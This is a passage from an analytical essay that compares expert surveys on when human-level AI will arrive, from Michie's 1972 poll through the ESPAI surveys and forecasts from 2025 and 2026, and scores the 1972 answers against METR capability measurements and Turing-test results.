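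The spread of AI research to new countries may partly explain why, as Grace claims, Michie's median was longer than those of later surveys. The North American researchers surveyed in 2016, who resemble the American part of Michie's sample more closely than the full ESPAI population does, had a horizon well beyond 50 years. However, the 2016 survey used a different definition, and place of study is only a rough stand-in for nationality. Grace and colleagues found that Asian respondents still expected HLMI significantly sooner in 2022 and 2023.

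### Criticisms and replies

Adamczewski argued that reporting the HLMI and full automation results separately lets readers pick the one they like. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the date for full automation.

Adamczewski combined the two questions with equal weight. With the median forecast instead of the average, the chance of full automation, in either sense, reaches 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date is 50 years after the survey, which matches the longer reading of Michie's median. The match is partly luck, since a different weighting would move the date. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence in combining the questions and very low confidence that the median was better than the average.

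One could object that the combined date is not an answer to either question that people received. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. That is fair, but the combined date also hides how divided respondents were. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The answers to Michie's poll were also widely spread, so in both cases the median is a poor guide to what most respondents believed.

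Adamczewski also criticised the type of curve that ESPAI fits to each person's three answers, because it can't always pass through all of them. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More flexible curves barely changed the overall result, so the choice of question matters far more than this flaw.

Grace answered other common criticisms in *FAQ* (October 2025). She argued that the 15% response rate was not low, because surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%. She also argued that people with strong views had little chance to self-select, because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given an earlier date than 2047.

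Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have dominated the results, but most of the forecasts came from people who had given the question little thought. Grace accepted that the predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average. She defended collecting them because policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Michie had introduced his own poll with a similar defence.

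### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon. The closest recent counterpart is an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey and defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

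The question was when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, not when it would first exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, assuming it does happen by then, a median year of 2050. The middle half of that forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had a median of 2047.

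The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that agreement doesn't come this century. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional forecast has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between its 50% point in 2050 and its 75% point in 2065, so the overall median is about 2057, or 31 years away. This is approximate because it treats the panel's median answers as one person's.

This definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows higher costs, so AGI should arrive before HLMI. But the forecast is later than the 2047 that ESPAI's respondents gave in 2023, possibly because a panel may take years to agree that AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with this kind of question in 2025, when it reported predictions of what panelists would say as ordinary probabilities. It restored the original wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the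 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

Public forecasting exercises can give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 from its 2025 forecasters for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. These forecasters chose to take part and are not a sample of AI researchers. A more recent survey did question AI researchers, but the result that made the news was about policy. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

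## How do the 1972 answers look now, and have experts always said "decades away"?

Experts have nearly always said that human-level AI was decades away, but their median estimate has ranged from 24 to 50 years in the main surveys since 1972. Since 2016 it has fallen by much more than the number of years that have passed. Of the 1972 answers, "more than 50 years" was right, "20 years" was wrong, and "50 years" was too early, though possibly not by much.

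### Has the answer stayed the same?

The median forecast in 1972 was 42 or 50 years, depending on how one reads Michie's options. It was about 27 years in 2012–13, and on the HLMI question it was 45 in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. All of these are "decades away", but that phrase is too broad to show that opinion stayed the same, since it also covers the 93 years that other respondents forecast in 2023 for automating every occupation.

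If experts always gave the same horizon, the date they named would move a year later every year. In the forty years between Michie's poll and Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date moved only 18 years later, from 2022 to 2040 (or 26 years, if the 1972 median was 2014). It then jumped to 2061, at least partly because HLMI is a stricter standard. The three ESPAI surveys are the best test of whether researchers change their minds, because they put the same question to similar groups. The date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then dropped from about 2060 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The horizon therefore shrank by 21 years between 2016 and 2023.

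"Always" is also too strong for the years between Michie's poll and the next one in 2005. Muehlhauser's impression, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), is that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. He cites Danny Hillis, who recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time Hillis joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and the early demonstrations had not scaled up. If Michie had repeated his poll in 1978, respondents might well have given longer timelines.

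The 2006 conference vote at Dartmouth also breaks the pattern of predicting success in a few decades, since about four fifths of the voters said "more than 50 years" or "never". The vote is weak evidence about experts' views, because the audience included students and, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, some voters may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness.

Individual predictions changed less. In the MIRI dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between a prediction's date and its horizon, which means later forecasters had only a slight tendency to give longer horizons. But most of the predictions were made in the last decade or two before the calculation, so the correlation is weak evidence about the long run.

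### Can a constant horizon be reasonable?

If experts always predict that AI is the same number of years away, they seem not to be learning. The world of 2015 differed from the world of 1975, if only because forty more years had passed without success, and a forecast based on facts about the world should reflect this. Some people suspect that forecasters choose a date near enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to check. AI Impacts thought the evidence for this motive was weak but accepted the general worry. It also offered a partial defence, since some reasonable probability distributions for the arrival of AI look the same after time has passed.

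The simplest such distribution gives human-level AI the same chance *p* of arriving every year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within fifty years is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. For the median to be fifty years, this must equal one half, so *p* is about 1.4%. A forecaster who believed this in 1972 would have given 2022 as the median date. If human-level AI had still not arrived by then, the yearly chance would be unchanged, so the forecaster could say "fifty years" again without contradiction, and the new median would be 2072.

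The 1972 answers roughly fit a constant yearly chance of success. With a median of 42 years, such a chance implies a 28% probability of success within 20 years and 56% within 50. In Michie's poll, 27% of respondents chose 20 years or less, and 59% chose 50 years or less. The match is partly guaranteed, because the 42-year median was calculated from those same two percentages. The comparison also treats disagreement among many people as if it were one person's uncertainty.

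Few people could seriously hold the constant-chance view, however, because it implies that fifty years of research and faster computers brought the goal no closer. The view might suit a field where success depends on a discovery that could come at any time, but not one where researchers can measure their progress. McCarthy told Michie something close to the former in 1972.

A more realistic forecaster is unsure how hard the problem is. This person might give even odds to AI being fairly easy, with a median wait of 20 years, or hard, with a median wait of 100, and assume a constant yearly chance of success in each case. The overall median is then about 41 years. Fifty years without success had only an 18% chance of happening if AI is easy, against 71% if it is hard. After such a wait, the probability that AI is easy therefore falls from 50% to 20%, and the median remaining wait rises to about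 73 years.

So someone who sees only the lack of success should often lengthen the horizon. Visible progress is a reason to shorten it, and the two can cancel out. A flat line on a graph of horizons could therefore come from careful forecasters weighing both or from careless ones repeating a habit. How forecasters respond to news is more informative. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the ESPAI surveys of 2022 and 2023, and the horizon fell by 13 years. Respondents may have overreacted, but they were not repeating a fixed number.

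### Scoring the answers

The head counts that Müller and Bostrom read off Michie's graph make it possible to score each option separately. Nobody had chosen five years.

| Answer in 1972 | Respondents | Came due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 | Wrong |
| 20 years | 17 | 1992 | Wrong |
| 50 years | 19 | 2022 | Too early |
| More than 50 years | 25 | No date | Right |

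The largest group did best because it made the weakest claim, that human-level AI would not exist by 2022. In 2015, Grace could say that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet failed. That share is now about 40%, all from people who named no date.

The 50-year answer did not look unreasonable as 2022 approached. Grace noted in 2015 that participants in recent surveys still gave at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by that year. Whether the answer has failed depends on the meaning of "adult human level", which Michie left respondents to interpret. Three standards, from loose to strict, show roughly how much the meaning can vary.

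The loosest standard is a machine that people mistake for a person in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then pick the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of games when the researchers had told it to play a shy young person who used slang, and in 36% when they had not. In their earlier *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2024), GPT-3.5, the type of model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, fooled judges in 20% of games, while ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, fooled them in 22%. If five minutes of chat is enough to meet this standard, the 50-year answer was about three years early.

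**Professional work.** Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. No machine came close in 2022. Late 2026 is harder to judge. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then reports the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

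AI models do worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can do this for coding and mathematics, but not for the choice of a research direction.

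The 27-hour figure is uncertain. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as the exact difficulty of a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the speed of improvement is much better established than the level.

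Work inside companies also seems to be harder for AI than tests are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is criticizing the extrapolations, not METR's own measurements. The extrapolations estimate a model's task length from its score on a general index of capability. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that "27 hours" applies to any 27-hour office job.

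This evidence shows AI doing a large part of some professions, above all programming, at least as well as skilled people, but it does not show AI doing most professions as well as a typical person. Many professions also involve physical work, which METR does not test. By this standard, the 50-year answer was at least four years too early.

Machines had not reached HLMI in 2022 and still have not. The standard covers every task, so one exception is enough to fail it, and METR found a couple in its judgement tests.

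### What forecasters expect in 2026

The 50-year answer was too early, but perhaps not by much, since some prominent forecasters expect human-level AI soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present the AI Futures Project's revised forecasts from November 2026, which use two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters all expect the automated researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that the broader system will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.

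These forecasters have changed their estimates recently. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds of an automated researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was a METR estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

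They then projected the trend forward in several ways, and most of the results put the arrival of the automated researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from the same METR estimate, and Newsroom America describes the published version of METR's study as heavily redacted. If the estimate is too high, those projections are too early.

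Two founders of Google DeepMind expect something similar. Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, the *Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to a report on Digg.

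These people are not a representative sample of the field. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI as their main work, and Hassabis and Legg have spent their careers trying to build it. Michie's respondents also worked in or near their subject, but he collected the views of 67 of them, including those who would never have volunteered a prediction. His poll is more like the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel than the forecasts that make headlines. The experts on that panel, questioned in spring 2026, gave a median of 2050 for general agreement that AGI exists.

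### How much credit would a near miss deserve?

If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the 50-year answer would have been six years early over a span of 56 years, an error of about 11%. On the other reading of the poll, with a median of 2014, it would have been 14 years early, an error of 25%. Either would be a good result for a forecast made that far ahead. If human-level AI arrives in 2047 instead, as the 2023 ESPAI respondents expected for HLMI, the 50-year answer would have been 25 years early over a span of 75 years, an error of a third.

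Even if human-level AI arrived in 2028, that would be poor evidence that the respondents knew something. The options were so far apart that a group whose real estimates centred on 40 years could also have produced a median of "50". The median also doesn't show the large individual errors, such as those of the 18 people who answered 10 or 20 years and would have been off by at least 36. And human-level AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check whether the same group would come close a second time.

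Nobody knows the respondents' reasons either, and there is reason to think many were wrong. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which learn from examples. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and research funding for them then dwindled to almost nothing, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Most of the programs Michie described in 1973 relied on searching through possibilities and on knowledge that people had entered by hand. A respondent who expected those methods to succeed after fifty years of improvement would have been nearly right about the date but wrong about the method. Another may have picked fifty years because they would have retired by then.

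### The industrial forecast

Michie's question about "significant industrial spin-off" is easier to settle, although he left "significant" undefined. The early 1980s brought expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986, 14 years after the poll, was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. According to the same textbook, the chemical company DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year. Respondents who expected industrial spin-off within 20 years were therefore right by any ordinary meaning of "significant", and those who chose 50 were too cautious. Five years was probably too soon, since that would have required a commercial success by 1977, and the textbook calls R1 the first successful commercial expert system.
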